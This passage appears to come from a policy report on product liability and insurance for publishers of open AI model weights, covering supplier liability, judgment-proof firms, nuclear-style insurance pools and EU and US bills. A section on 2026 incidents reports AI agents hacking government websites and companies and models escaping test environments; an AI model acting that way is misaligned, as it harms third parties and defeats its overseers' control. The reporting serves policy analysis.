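| Defendant, in other specialties | +1 (not significant) |

The companies' patenting did not fall, so they seem to have kept inventing while they delayed new products. They probably delayed partly because a plaintiff's lawyer can present a redesign as evidence that the old product was defective. Unison had the same worry about its electronic ignition system for aircraft.

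The comparison could mislead if something else, such as bad publicity, caused both the lawsuits and the delays. Galasso and Luo therefore looked for changes in litigation that had little to do with a company's plans for new products. From 1999 to 2019, the FDA let makers of about 100 types of device report many injuries and malfunctions in summaries that it did not publish. Lawyers search the public reports for potential cases, and the researchers found that only the public reports predicted lawsuits. They also used *Riegel v. Medtronic*, a 2008 Supreme Court decision that barred many state-law claims over devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review. Litigation over those devices then fell relative to other high-risk devices.

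When the researchers used only the variation in lawsuits linked to the hidden reports or to *Riegel*, they still found that litigation reduced new products. But these estimates imply that a lawsuit lowers the chance of a new application by more than 100 percentage points, which is impossible. They support the direction of the effect, but the 40 per cent figure is still a better guide to its size.

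Products introduced during or after litigation seem to have been safer. Deaths and injuries made up a smaller share of their reported problems, about 21 percentage points smaller for products introduced during litigation. A larger share of the patents companies filed during litigation also related to safety. But the researchers had no figures on how often doctors used each device, so they could not calculate injury rates. Doctors may also have avoided using these products on their sickest patients.

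Lawsuits against device makers had a narrow effect, but lawsuits against DuPont also affected implants unrelated to jaws. The most likely explanation is that DuPont gave up almost nothing by leaving the implant market, while a device maker that abandoned its devices would have no business left. Galasso and Luo conclude that American product liability generally does little to discourage innovation, and they treat implant materials and childhood vaccines as exceptions. However, their second study covers only leading companies, and a small firm might not survive seven years of litigation.

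### Open-weight developers as suppliers

Galasso and Luo expect the problem they found in implants to arise in AI and robotics too, because start-ups are important in both fields and often cannot pay large claims. Suppose a start-up fine-tunes one of Nvidia's open models to advise patients about their medicines. The advice injures several people, and the start-up goes bankrupt. Nvidia may have earned nothing from the start-up's use of the model and may never have heard of the company, but it is by far the richest firm the patients could sue. When deciding whether to release such a model, Nvidia would therefore expect almost no gain from this kind of use, but it could have to pay almost any damages in full.

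The Brookings article describes a theory by the economists Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier about when suppliers should cover what a bankrupt customer can't pay. Having suppliers cover these losses works well if they can tell which customers are dangerous and charge them more. If they can't, they may raise the price for everyone or stop selling, which also hurts careful customers. An open-weight developer usually knows even less about its users than DuPont knew about Vitek. The suppliers that kept selling to implant makers asked for proof of insurance, but a developer can't demand this from everyone who downloads its weights. It could ask for proof from the large hosts that must already sign a separate agreement under some licences.

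Unlike DuPont, which could refuse to supply implant makers and still sell Teflon for frying pans, a developer that publishes weights cannot refuse a customer, even if its licence forbids medical use. Suppose medical uses bring the solvent publisher from the worked example only 0.1 million of the 3 million dollars it gains each year, but cause 4 million of its 5 million in expected liability. If it could exclude those uses, it would publish, because it would gain 2.9 million and expect to pay 1 million. Because it can't, it compares 3 million with 5 million and withholds the model from everyone. The developer of a closed model is more like DuPont, since it can block medical requests or accept them only under a special contract.

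Users of open weights would feel the loss more slowly than implant makers did. An implant maker needed more material for every device, but a start-up can keep running a model it has already downloaded. It may also be able to switch to another publisher's model, including a Chinese one, without anyone's permission. By contrast, Congress found in 1998 that foreign suppliers were refusing to sell materials for some implants made in the United States.

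The effect on developers' own research would vary. If Nvidia stopped publishing models, it could, like DuPont, keep doing research for its main business, but a start-up with no other product could not.

The case for protecting the supplier is also weaker for AI. Teflon did not become dangerous until Vitek designed a bad implant with it, and Vitek was in a better position than DuPont to test the implant. An AI model may have a dangerous ability before anyone modifies it, and the original developer may understand that ability better than the firms that build on the model. If an attacker uses a downloaded model to break into a hospital, no manufacturer between the developer and the patients could have tested the product or paid for the damage.

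The 1998 Act relied on such a manufacturer. Implant makers had to register with the FDA and list their products, so a judge could usually tell from the records whether a defendant had made the implant or only supplied material for it. No similar register exists for people who fine-tune models. Lawmakers could still copy the Act's exception for goods that do not match their specifications. For instance, a developer might lose its protection if its model failed safety tests that the developer had told users it passed.

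Shielding the developer would leave the firms that use its model responsible for the harm they cause, which could encourage safer products. In earlier research that Brookings summarises, Galasso and Luo found that medical device patenting fell in states that limited doctors' liability. Doctors who face lawsuits want equipment that helps them avoid mistakes, and inventors respond to that demand. A hospital that had to pay for its chatbot's errors would have reason to buy better tests and monitoring for it, although this incentive would not apply to an attacker using a model to cause harm.

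## Firms that cannot pay, and the role of insurance

Patients sued DuPont largely because Vitek, which had designed their jaw implants, was bankrupt. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages a court could award. Such a firm can take on a risk more cheaply than DuPont could, because it expects to pay for only part of the harm. Heavier liability may therefore drive rich firms out of a dangerous business and draw poorer ones in. Governments often respond by requiring every firm in the business to buy insurance, but then a firm that no insurer will cover has to close.

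### Why firms with few assets take more risk

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) argues that a person with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. An electricity company with $100 million in assets might therefore build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, even if the plant is bad for society. Once it has built the plant, it might also spend too little on safety.

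Negligence law reduces the second problem, because a firm that takes proper care escapes liability. The publisher in the earlier example has a model with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing 5 billion dollars of damage, and could cut that risk by a quarter with screening that costs 1 million dollars a year. Under strict liability, screening saves the publisher a quarter of its expected liability, which is more than the cost of screening only if the publisher has over 4 billion dollars in assets. Under negligence, screening saves it all of its expected liability, so screening is worth the cost once its assets pass 1 billion. A publisher with 2 billion would therefore screen under negligence but not under strict liability, and one with 200 million would not screen under either rule.

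Firms that cannot pay damages weaken one argument for strict liability. Weil expects strict liability to make developers look for better safeguards, but it has that effect only on developers with enough money to lose.

Firms with few assets also have little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. If the person with 30,000 dollars bought 100,000 dollars of cover, 70 percent of the premium would pay for losses that the victims would otherwise bear.

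### Small firms in hazardous industries

A large company can also limit its liability by handing its dangerous work to a small one that cannot pay large damages. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for signs of this in American industries where workers faced serious risks. They focused on hazards that cause disease long after exposure, because the delay gives owners time to sell the business or wind it up before anyone sues.

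Courts and legislatures changed the liability rules for such hazards in the early 1970s. Ringleb and Wiggins used regressions to study the entry of small firms between 1967 and 1980, and linked the new rules to a substantial change in the rate at which small corporations entered risky sectors. They concluded that the incentive to evade liability had increased the number of small corporations in the whole American economy by roughly 20 per cent.

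That is a very large effect, and the method can't establish it firmly. Figures on entry don't show whether a particular task moved from a large company to a small one, and a small new firm may be careful and adequately insured. The federal government also created new agencies for workplace safety and the environment in the early 1970s. If those agencies watched large factories more closely than small workshops, dangerous work could have moved to small firms without any change in liability.

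Studies of other companies have found similar results. *Liability and Organizational Choice* (Brooks 2002) cites research by Jay Barney and colleagues, who found that firms facing more liability for workers' exposure to hazardous materials were more likely to outsource parts of their production. James Rebitzer found that petrochemical companies often left contract workers' safety training to contractors, even when the companies could have done it better themselves.

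Open weights create a similar delay. A start-up could publish a model and close two years later, leaving copies in use and nobody to sue.

### Oil tankers after the Exxon Valdez

Oil shipping seemed likely to repeat the pattern. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. The act raised shipowners' liability under federal law and let states go further. Twenty of the 23 coastal states set no limit on what a company could owe. In 1991, Oil & Gas Journal's *U.S. Oil Spill Law to Cause Growing Tanker Problem* reported that tanker owners worldwide were looking for ways to shield themselves, and that industry officials thought some of these methods could lead to more spills. Many people expected careful companies to leave American waters to operators with rusty ships and little money.

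Brooks checked this prediction against federal shipping records for about 20 of the largest oil companies. Vessels they operated carried 29 per cent of the crude oil shipped by water within the United States in 1989, 62 per cent in 1990, and about 67 per cent from 1992. The quantity they carried rose from 52 million tons in 1989 to 110 million in 1990. In Britain, where the law had not changed, large oil companies carried 12 per cent more in 1990 and less the next year.

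The large companies mostly took the work in-house. A few sold shipping businesses, including Ashland and Marathon on the Great Lakes, and others put their ships into separate subsidiaries. Exxon's shipping company dropped "Exxon" from its name, though the company denied trying to avoid liability. Shell and the French firm Elf Aquitaine said they would stop calling at American ports but kept chartering ships there. A study for the Department of Energy followed 25 of the best-known independent tanker companies and found almost no change in their American business.

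Brooks explains the result with a numerical example. Shipping some oil is worth 100 to an oil company if there is no accident. An accident destroys that value and does another 1,000 of damage. If the company ships the oil itself and takes great care, which costs 10, the chance of an accident is 1 per cent and its expected profit is 99 − 10 − 10 = 79. A contractor with assets of 500 would spend only 2 on care and have a 2 per cent chance of an accident. But it could pay only about half the damage, so the two firms' combined expected profit would be 98 − 2 − 10 = 86, and the oil company would hire the contractor.

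If there is a chance *q* that a court makes the oil company pay what the contractor can't, the joint profit falls to 86 − 10*q*, and hiring the contractor is a mistake once *q* passes 70 per cent. If the damage doubles to 2,000, that threshold falls to 57 per cent. If *q* is zero, however, doubling the damage increases the contractor's advantage from 7 to 17. Higher damages can therefore encourage or discourage outsourcing, depending on whether courts can make the oil company cover the contractor's shortfall. After 1990 they often could. Florida, for example, made the owner of the oil pay any clean-up costs that the shipowner did not.

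The shipping figures call for some caution. The jump came in the same calendar year as a law that Congress passed in August, while the large companies' share of American tanker capacity barely moved until 1992. They could have operated ships that others owned, but a change in how officials recorded operators might also explain such a sudden rise. Brooks also can't separate the effect of higher damages from the effect of holding companies responsible for their contractors, because both increased at once.

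Oil spills from tankers and barges fell from 706 in 1990 to 435 in 1996, and the volume spilled after 1990 stayed far below the levels of the 1980s. Liability may have contributed, but the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 also required double hulls, and oil companies began inspecting chartered ships more strictly.

The tanker study suggests that a rich developer would gain little from paying a small firm to publish a risky model's open weights, as long as courts could hold the developer responsible. But a rule that made publishers liable for what every user does with the weights would go much further than Florida's. Oil companies chose their contractors and could inspect the contractors' ships, whereas a publisher usually doesn't know who has downloaded its model.

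### Making firms buy insurance

Compulsory insurance makes a firm with few assets pay in advance for harm it could not pay for afterwards. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) gives the example of someone with 100,000 dollars whose activity has a 1 per cent chance of causing 1 million dollars of harm. Without insurance, their expected liability is only 1,000 dollars. If the law requires 500,000 dollars of cover, the premium is 5,000 dollars, which is much closer to the expected harm of 10,000 dollars.

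The best amount of compulsory cover can be less than the full harm. The table applies this to an open publisher with 100 million dollars in assets, which gains 3 million a year from a release. As before, an accident would do 5 billion dollars of damage, and the release is good for society if the risk of an accident is 1 in 1,000 but bad if it is 1 in 50. The costs are a fair premium plus the publisher's expected loss of its own assets.

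| Cover the law requires | Yearly cost at 1 in 1,000 (millions of dollars) | Yearly cost at 1 in 50 (millions of dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1: releases | 2: releases |
| 1 billion dollars | 1.1: releases | 22: holds back |
| 5 billion dollars | 5: holds back | 100: holds back |

Without insurance, the publisher releases the dangerous model. If it must insure the full damage, it withholds both that model and the useful one. Requiring 1 billion of cover leads it to make the right decisions, withholding the dangerous model and releasing the useful one, but a legislature would be unlikely to choose such a figure.

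Some firms can't pay the premium even when their activity would be worth it. Shavell notes that the benefits may not be monetary, or may arrive only after the premium is due. An open-weight publisher's gain, for example, may come from later chip sales or from a reputation that attracts investors.

Requiring a minimum level of assets is an alternative, but it can exclude even more firms. In Shavell's example, a chemical plant might cause several million dollars of damage, but its expected harm is only $100,000. Requiring the owner to have $2 million would shut out someone who could easily pay for the expected harm.

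Insurance also affects how carefully firms behave. If an insurer can check a firm's precautions and charge less for good ones, the firm has a strong reason to take them. If it can't, the firm may take less care than it would without insurance. Shavell describes an electricity company worth $200 million that has to buy $1 billion of cover. It might skip some safety inspections it would have paid for when its own $200 million was at risk. The Soviet Union banned liability insurance, apparently because officials feared it would make firms less careful.

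Texas provides the best evidence on how compulsory insurance affects an industry. In 2001 it began requiring oil and gas drillers to buy private insurance for damage beyond their own assets. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used state records to compare small and large drillers before and after the change, and found that small firms' environmental performance improved substantially and their production fell. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that small drillers broke water-protection rules less often, while large drillers' behaviour hardly changed. The small firms with the worst records left the market.

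Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records. Some of it stopped, mainly at expensive wells where the harm may have exceeded the benefit. The barrier to entry seems to have done good here because it excluded the firms that should have left. But Texan insurers could look up a driller's past violations before setting a premium. Where insurers know less, the same requirement may also shut out careful small firms.

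### Nuclear power's shared insurance

The US nuclear industry must carry insurance, and the law limits what it can owe. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to reassure private investors, who would not accept the risk of an accident that could cost more than their companies were worth. The act channels claims to the plant's operator and its insurance. If a faulty valve contributes to an accident, the valve's manufacturer does not need separate cover for the public's losses.

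Private insurance is the first layer of cover for nuclear accidents. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, operators buy 500 million dollars of cover for each site, and the average premium in 2025 was about 1.5 million dollars. American Nuclear Insurers sells this policy, which covers nuclear accidents that ordinary insurance excludes.

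The second layer applies when an accident costs more than 500 million dollars. The owners of every large reactor must then contribute equally, up to about 158 million dollars a reactor, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). With 95 reactors, that comes to about 15 billion dollars. The owners pay nothing into this layer until an accident happens, and then they can pay in yearly instalments. The American Nuclear Society puts the two layers together at about 16.1 billion dollars per accident. That is slightly more than the sum of these figures, probably because the Act allows a surcharge of up to 5 per cent on the contributions.

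The industry's liability stops there. Congress has extended the Act until 2065.

European governments pay a large share of a big nuclear claim, while American reactor owners pay for one another's accidents. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) reports that the Paris Convention on nuclear liability provides for at least 700 million euros of private insurance, another 500 million from the country concerned and 300 million from the member states together.

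People disagree about whether the American cap is a subsidy. NEI, the industry's trade association, points out in *Long-term Extension of Price-Anderson Needed to Advance Clean Energy Tech* that the Act makes more private money available to victims than the next ten largest national systems combined. Critics answer that a large accident could cost far more than the fund holds. EBSCO, a reference publisher, also reports the complaint that the cap protects plants even after negligence or misconduct. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) add in *Catastrophic Liability* that limiting liability does not limit the damage itself.

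The cap is a subsidy in the economic sense, because someone else bears the losses above it. Its size depends on how likely those losses are. Suppose a reactor had a one-in-a-million chance each year of an accident costing 100 billion dollars. The fund would leave about 84 billion dollars unpaid, so the expected loss would be 84,000 dollars a year, a small sum for a power company. If the chance were 1 in 100,000, the expected loss would be 840,000 dollars a year, more than half the average premium for private cover. Either sum is less than the cap was worth to investors in 1957 if they would not have built the plants without it.

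The shared layer does little to penalize carelessness, because the company that caused the accident contributes no more per reactor than its most careful competitor. But it gives every operator a financial reason to worry about the others' safety.

### Trout's proposal for AI

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a version of this system for frontier developers, covering events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Only the developer would be liable, whether or not it had been careless, and it would have to insure itself up to a cap. Bankruptcy already limits what developers pay, so if the cap is well above a developer's assets and the developer must insure up to it, victims can collect more than they could under unlimited liability. Trout doubts that a cap much above, say, 200 billion dollars would make developers more careful.

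The developers most willing to build a dangerous system are likely to be those that most underestimate its danger. Insurance could also correct for this error, because developers would face a premium based on the insurer's estimate of the danger before they build the system.

Trout expects insurers to act as a kind of private regulator. Because the risk is so large, they would probably have to pool their money, as nuclear insurers do. A pool has no competitors to copy its safety research or win its customers by setting weaker conditions, so it can fund research into the causes of accidents and press for stricter rules. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) sends engineers to inspect plants. A separate insurer, owned jointly by the nuclear utilities, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which also inspects plants. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings,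 the institute took its warnings to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive lost his job.

This part of the proposal suits closed models better than open ones. An inspector can visit a reactor every year or examine the servers that run a closed model, but cannot examine thousands of private copies of an open model's weights. Under exclusive liability, a firm that carelessly fine-tuned an open model would also owe nothing for a resulting catastrophe, while the publisher would have to insure against what that firm and every other user might do.

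Kierans and colleagues draw a similar lesson from the rule that nuclear operators are liable for harm caused by outsiders if the operators' security was inadequate. They think AI companies should remain responsible for misuse of their systems. But a developer that has released its model's weights can no longer guard them the way a power company guards its fuel.

A shared fund would also be harder to set up with so few members. The operators of 95 nuclear reactors can raise 15 billion dollars by paying 158 million per reactor, but five AI developers would each have to pay 3 billion after an accident to raise the same amount. Some technology companies could do that easily, but a start-up probably could not.

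### Insurance for AI companies

Insurers have been cautious about AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI claims. Berkley's wording would exclude any claim involving actual or alleged use of AI. AIG said it had no plans at that point to use its exclusions. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

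Some insurers saw AI as a business opportunity. In 2025 Armilla, a start-up, began offering companies a policy through Lloyd's of London that pays out if an AI tool performs worse than the insurer initially expected. Armilla's chief executive gave the example of a chatbot whose accuracy fell from 95 per cent to 85 per cent. This approach needs a known product and a test of how well it works. It does not suit a developer whose weights other people have changed, because the insurer never tested the changed model.

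The largest developers have bought limited cover. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had insurance of up to 300 million dollars for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources thought the true figure was much lower. A payout of 300 million would cover only 6 per cent of the losses from the 5-billion-dollar accident in the worked example. Whether such a policy would cover a stranger's misuse of published weights depends on its wording, and companies rarely publish their insurance policies.

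### Why published weights are hard to insure

An insurer first needs to know what its customer might owe, and American law does not yet provide a clear answer. Eastland (2026) reported in October, in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferred existing liability law to new AI rules. Legal experts told her that existing law might not be strong enough to hold anyone accountable for what AI agents do. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts that insurers and customers will argue even about what counts as an "AI incident". If the answer to any of these questions changed after an insurer sold a policy, the premium could be far too low.

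Insurers normally estimate the chance of a claim from past accidents, but catastrophic AI accidents have no such record. Nuclear insurers had the same problem and dealt with it by studying how a reactor could fail. An insurer could study a model in the same way before release, but it would have to guess how people would fine-tune the model, what software they would connect to it and how many would use it for crime. Trout notes that insurers charge extra when they are unsure of a risk, so even a publisher with a fairly safe model would pay a higher premium.

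Suppose half the publishers asking for insurance have models with a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster, and half have models with a 1-in-50 chance. If an insurer could tell them apart, it would charge 1 million dollars a year for 1 billion dollars of cover on a safer model and 20 million on a more dangerous one. If it can't, it has to charge everyone about 10.5 million. A publisher that gains 3 million a year would withhold even the safer model, so the insurance requirement that worked well in the earlier table would stop useful releases too.

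Many claims could also arrive at once. An insurer with 1,000 customers, each with a 1 per cent chance of a 1-million-dollar claim this year, expects to pay about 10 million dollars. If the customers' accidents are unrelated, it will very rarely pay more than 20 million. If they all rely on the same model, and a single flaw in it has a 1 per cent chance of hurting every one of them, the expected payment is the same, but once in a hundred years, on average, the insurer will owe 1 billion dollars. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of 400 or 500 million dollars at one company, but not one mistake by an AI provider that led to thousands of losses.

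A widely used closed model also poses this danger, but its developer can correct the flaw on its own servers. The insurer can make that correction a condition of renewal, just as it can require a factory owner to repair a dangerous boiler. Once weights are published, the threat of cancellation comes too late because the publisher cannot fix copies that others have downloaded. The publisher may still face claims over those copies after the insurer has ended its coverage.

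An insurer could reduce these difficulties by covering only the original model, for a fixed number of years and up to a modest limit. A publisher might well be able to afford such a policy but would still bear the risk from fine-tuned copies itself.

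## How existing and proposed AI rules treat open weights

Legislators have proposed very different rules for how much of the risk from fine-tuned copies stays with the publisher. The rules differ on five points: what a victim must prove, who counts as the developer after someone else fine-tunes a model, whether published weights get special treatment, how long liability lasts, and how large a developer must be for the rules to apply.

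### What is law and what is proposed

The most important rule already adopted is the European Union's Product Liability Directive of 2024. It replaces a 1985 law and applies to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. The directive counts software as a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet, and its preamble treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer.

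The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people suing under national negligence law. If a victim proved that a developer had been careless, a court could in some cases have presumed that the carelessness caused the AI system's harmful output. This presumption would have helped victims most when an attacker used a downloaded model. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

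California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the most expensive AI models, in August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, objecting that it focused on a model's size and cost without considering how risky its use was. In 2025 he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents but gives victims no new right to damages.

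U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would class AI systems as products so that people could bring product liability claims, according to Office of Senator Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. The sponsors had chatbots in mind. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* quotes the bill's finding that several teenagers died after a chatbot exploited them.

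The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, has written two model bills for American states. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, covers only disasters, while the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* also covers ordinary injuries.

### The break-ins of 2026

Several newer bills respond to incidents in 2026 in which AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into other people's computers. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reported that AI firms had disclosed several cases of frontier models hacking government websites and outside companies. In a September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups cited the summer's "wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and asked Senate leaders for binding safety standards.

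At the end of September, Hawley announced a bill that he and Senator Chris Murphy introduced (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, October 1, 2026). It would make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Both could also face criminal penalties for hacking.

Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents harm them, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

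The SAFE AI Act is mainly a safety bill that includes a liability rule. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline in November and a discussion draft on December 2. Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford write in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months.

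Jacobs was describing models that escaped from a developer's own test environment. A liability rule for "unintended actions" might still apply if a stranger ran a downloaded copy as an agent and it went out of control. The rule fits much less well if the stranger told the agent to attack a hospital, because the agent did what its user intended, and a court would have to decide whose intentions count.

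The Trump administration would rather rely on lawsuits than on new rules. Eastland reports that David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, takes the same view as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that the president wants the Justice Department to step in if models get out of hand. In late September the president persuaded AI executives to sign safety commitments, which he called "morally binding". On October 9, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the administration's new AI task force told companies to report incidents immediately and remedy "any and all harm", but did not say what would happen if they failed to.

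Some lawyers doubt that existing law can hold AI firms accountable, but Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, was more optimistic at Hawley's hearing. He testified that state tort law was flexible enough to provide a basis for accountability, though criminal hacking laws often require proof of intent, which lawmakers had defined with humans in mind. He still urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.

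### What a victim would have to prove

Under the EU directive, the victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts consider how people could foreseeably use it. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court must presume it once the victim has shown that it is likely. This gives victims some of the help that the withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have given them.

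However, only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damage to private property or loss of personal data. If an attacker used a downloaded model to wreck a factory's machines, the factory's owner would have to rely on national law.

The AI LEAD Act would let businesses as well as consumers sue. The Senate Judiciary Committee's section-by-section summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, lists four grounds for suing a developer: defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and selling an unreasonably dangerous or defective product. Only the last resembles traditional strict liability.

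SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. An earlier version required "reasonable assurance" that a developer's safety plan would prevent such harm. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, argued that developers should pay for a catastrophe whether or not the state could prove that the plan fell short, because they would otherwise concentrate on formal compliance.

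The ARCH Act follows that approach. It would declare the development and release of frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity, the legal category that traditionally includes blasting with explosives, and make developers strictly liable. The rule would apply only to a "catastrophic harm", which means one of the following:

- at least 100 deaths
- at least 500 serious injuries or illnesses
- more than $1 billion of property damage within 12 months
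- significant disruption of critical infrastructure

Roll Call reports that Hawley's bill uses a recklessness standard, which is the hardest of these standards for a victim to meet because it normally requires proof that the defendant knew of a serious risk and ignored it. A publisher might well be reckless if it released a model's weights after finding in testing that the model could attack power stations, but it might only be negligent if it never ran the test.

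### Who is the developer after fine-tuning

Without a specific rule on fine-tuning, a model's original developer may escape liability. In *AI Insight Forum*, a statement to the Senate for LawAI, Arnold (2023) warned that courts may treat a criminal's deliberate act, or a change to the model, as a new cause that relieves the developer of responsibility. Victims could then sue only a small, hostile group with little money.

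SB 1047 would have assigned responsibility for a fine-tuned model according to how much computing and money went into the fine-tuning. A person who fine-tuned a covered model would have become its developer only after using at least 3 × 10²⁵ computing operations at a cost of more than $10 million. Otherwise, the result would have been a "covered model derivative", and the original developer's duty of care would have extended to it. If someone else had spent $5,000 removing the safeguards from a covered model that Meta had published, Meta would still have had to show that it had taken reasonable care to prevent the consequences.

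The EU has a similar test in its AI Act, which regulates developers but does not compensate victims. Under Commission guidelines from 2025, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes responsible as its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Very few people who fine-tune a frontier model would come close to that.

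Under the Product Liability Directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially counts as the manufacturer of the modified version. Unless product safety law sets its own test, a modification is substantial if it makes the product more dangerous and changes its performance or purpose in a way that the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee. A start-up that turned a general model into a medical adviser could meet that definition. But a court might decide that removing a model's safeguards is not a substantial modification, because publishers know that people do this and a competent risk assessment would foresee it.

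Under the Future of Life Institute's product liability bill, the original developer would stop being treated as the manufacturer only if it proved that someone had changed the model in an unforeseeable way and that the change had caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning would not count, and neither would any modification that the developer should have known the release would make possible. An open-weight publisher would therefore have very little basis for this defense. A company that modified the model could also be liable for its own part in the harm, and a victim could collect the full amount from either company.

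Under the ARCH Act, only frontier developers in the "chain of development" could be liable, and each could have to pay the full loss. The chain includes the developer of the base model and any frontier developer that released the weights. A start-up that did not train at frontier scale would be exempt from the Act, although its victims could still sue it for negligence.

The AI LEAD Act would treat anyone who substantially modifies a system as a developer. It would also make a business that uses a model liable when the developer cannot be made to pay. Suppose an American hospital downloads a Chinese model and runs it unmodified, and a defect in the model injures patients. If the Chinese publisher is insolvent or beyond the reach of American courts, the patients could sue the hospital instead. The hospital could then try to recover the money from the publisher. Under the 1998 law on implant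 materials, by contrast, one company's bankruptcy normally did not make another company in the supply chain liable.

### What the rules say about published weights

The EU directive excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. Under its preamble, placing such software in a public repository does not by itself count as putting it on the market. A university that publicly posts the weights of a research model will normally owe nothing under the directive. A toy company that builds that model into a talking doll is liable for the model's defects.

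The exclusion does not apply if the supplier charges for the software, or asks for personal data and uses it for anything beyond making the software more secure or compatible. A developer that collects a share of revenue from large hosts, as some recent licences provide, would find it hard to argue that it supplied the model non-commercially. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers a chipmaker that gives away weights to increase demand for its chips. The chipmaker receives neither money nor data from the people who download the model, but it is plainly acting for business reasons, and European courts will have to decide whether that makes the supply commercial.

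They may also have to decide whether open weights are open-source software. The preamble describes such software as having source code that people share openly and can freely use, modify and redistribute. Models released without their training data, or under licences that forbid certain uses, may not fit that description.

Under the directive, a manufacturer can be liable for failing to provide a safety update, but the preamble makes an exception if the owner does not install an update the manufacturer supplied. A publisher that posts a corrected model would therefore have some protection against claims that it should have fixed the old copies. It could still be liable if the original model was defective when it was released.

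SB 1047 made a similar allowance. Developers would have had to be able to shut down only the copies of a model they controlled, so a developer that released a model's weights would not have had to shut down copies other people had downloaded.

The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill makes fewer allowances. Although it does not declare open release defective in itself, a court would have to consider matters on which publishers are at a disadvantage, including:

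- whether people could monitor the model and intervene in time
- whether the developer could update or withdraw it
- how well its safeguards resisted removal by fine-tuning

Developers would also have to keep logs of the model's behaviour for at least six years. If a publisher of open weights could not produce logs from other people's computers, the court could assume that the missing logs would have helped the victim's case.

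Under the ARCH Act's clause on open weights, a publisher would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of the weights, or from any model derived from them, if the harm occurs within five years of release. The rule could reach very widely even if only one state enacted it, because it would apply to any model that people can access from within that state. The developer of a closed model could block customers there, but a publisher of open weights would find it practically impossible to keep its files out.

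The official summary of the AI LEAD Act lists no special rule for open weights, but two general provisions would affect them. The Act would apply to any lawsuit filed after it becomes law, even if the harm and the conduct that caused it came earlier, so a publisher could face claims over weights it released years ago. A foreign developer would also have to appoint an American agent to receive legal papers before making a system available in the United States. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop a developer that did not comply, but an order against Moonshot AI, for example, would not remove the copies of Kimi that Americans had already downloaded.

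Rules that apply before release avoid that problem. The SAFE AI Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would both require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would also let the government block dangerous models, although it sets no binding safety standards. Hashim and colleagues note that none of the three would override stronger state laws. A state could therefore still adopt a law like the ARCH Act, under which a publisher could remain liable even after passing a federal review.

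Arnold asked Congress to consider strict liability for harm from the malicious use of model weights, whether the weights were stolen or published by the developer. He pointed out that if the law penalised only theft, a developer could avoid liability by publishing its weights. But he also called open release a major source of innovation, and suggested that Congress could limit strict liability to the largest developers or let developers that publish weights apply for a safe harbour.

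### How long liability would last

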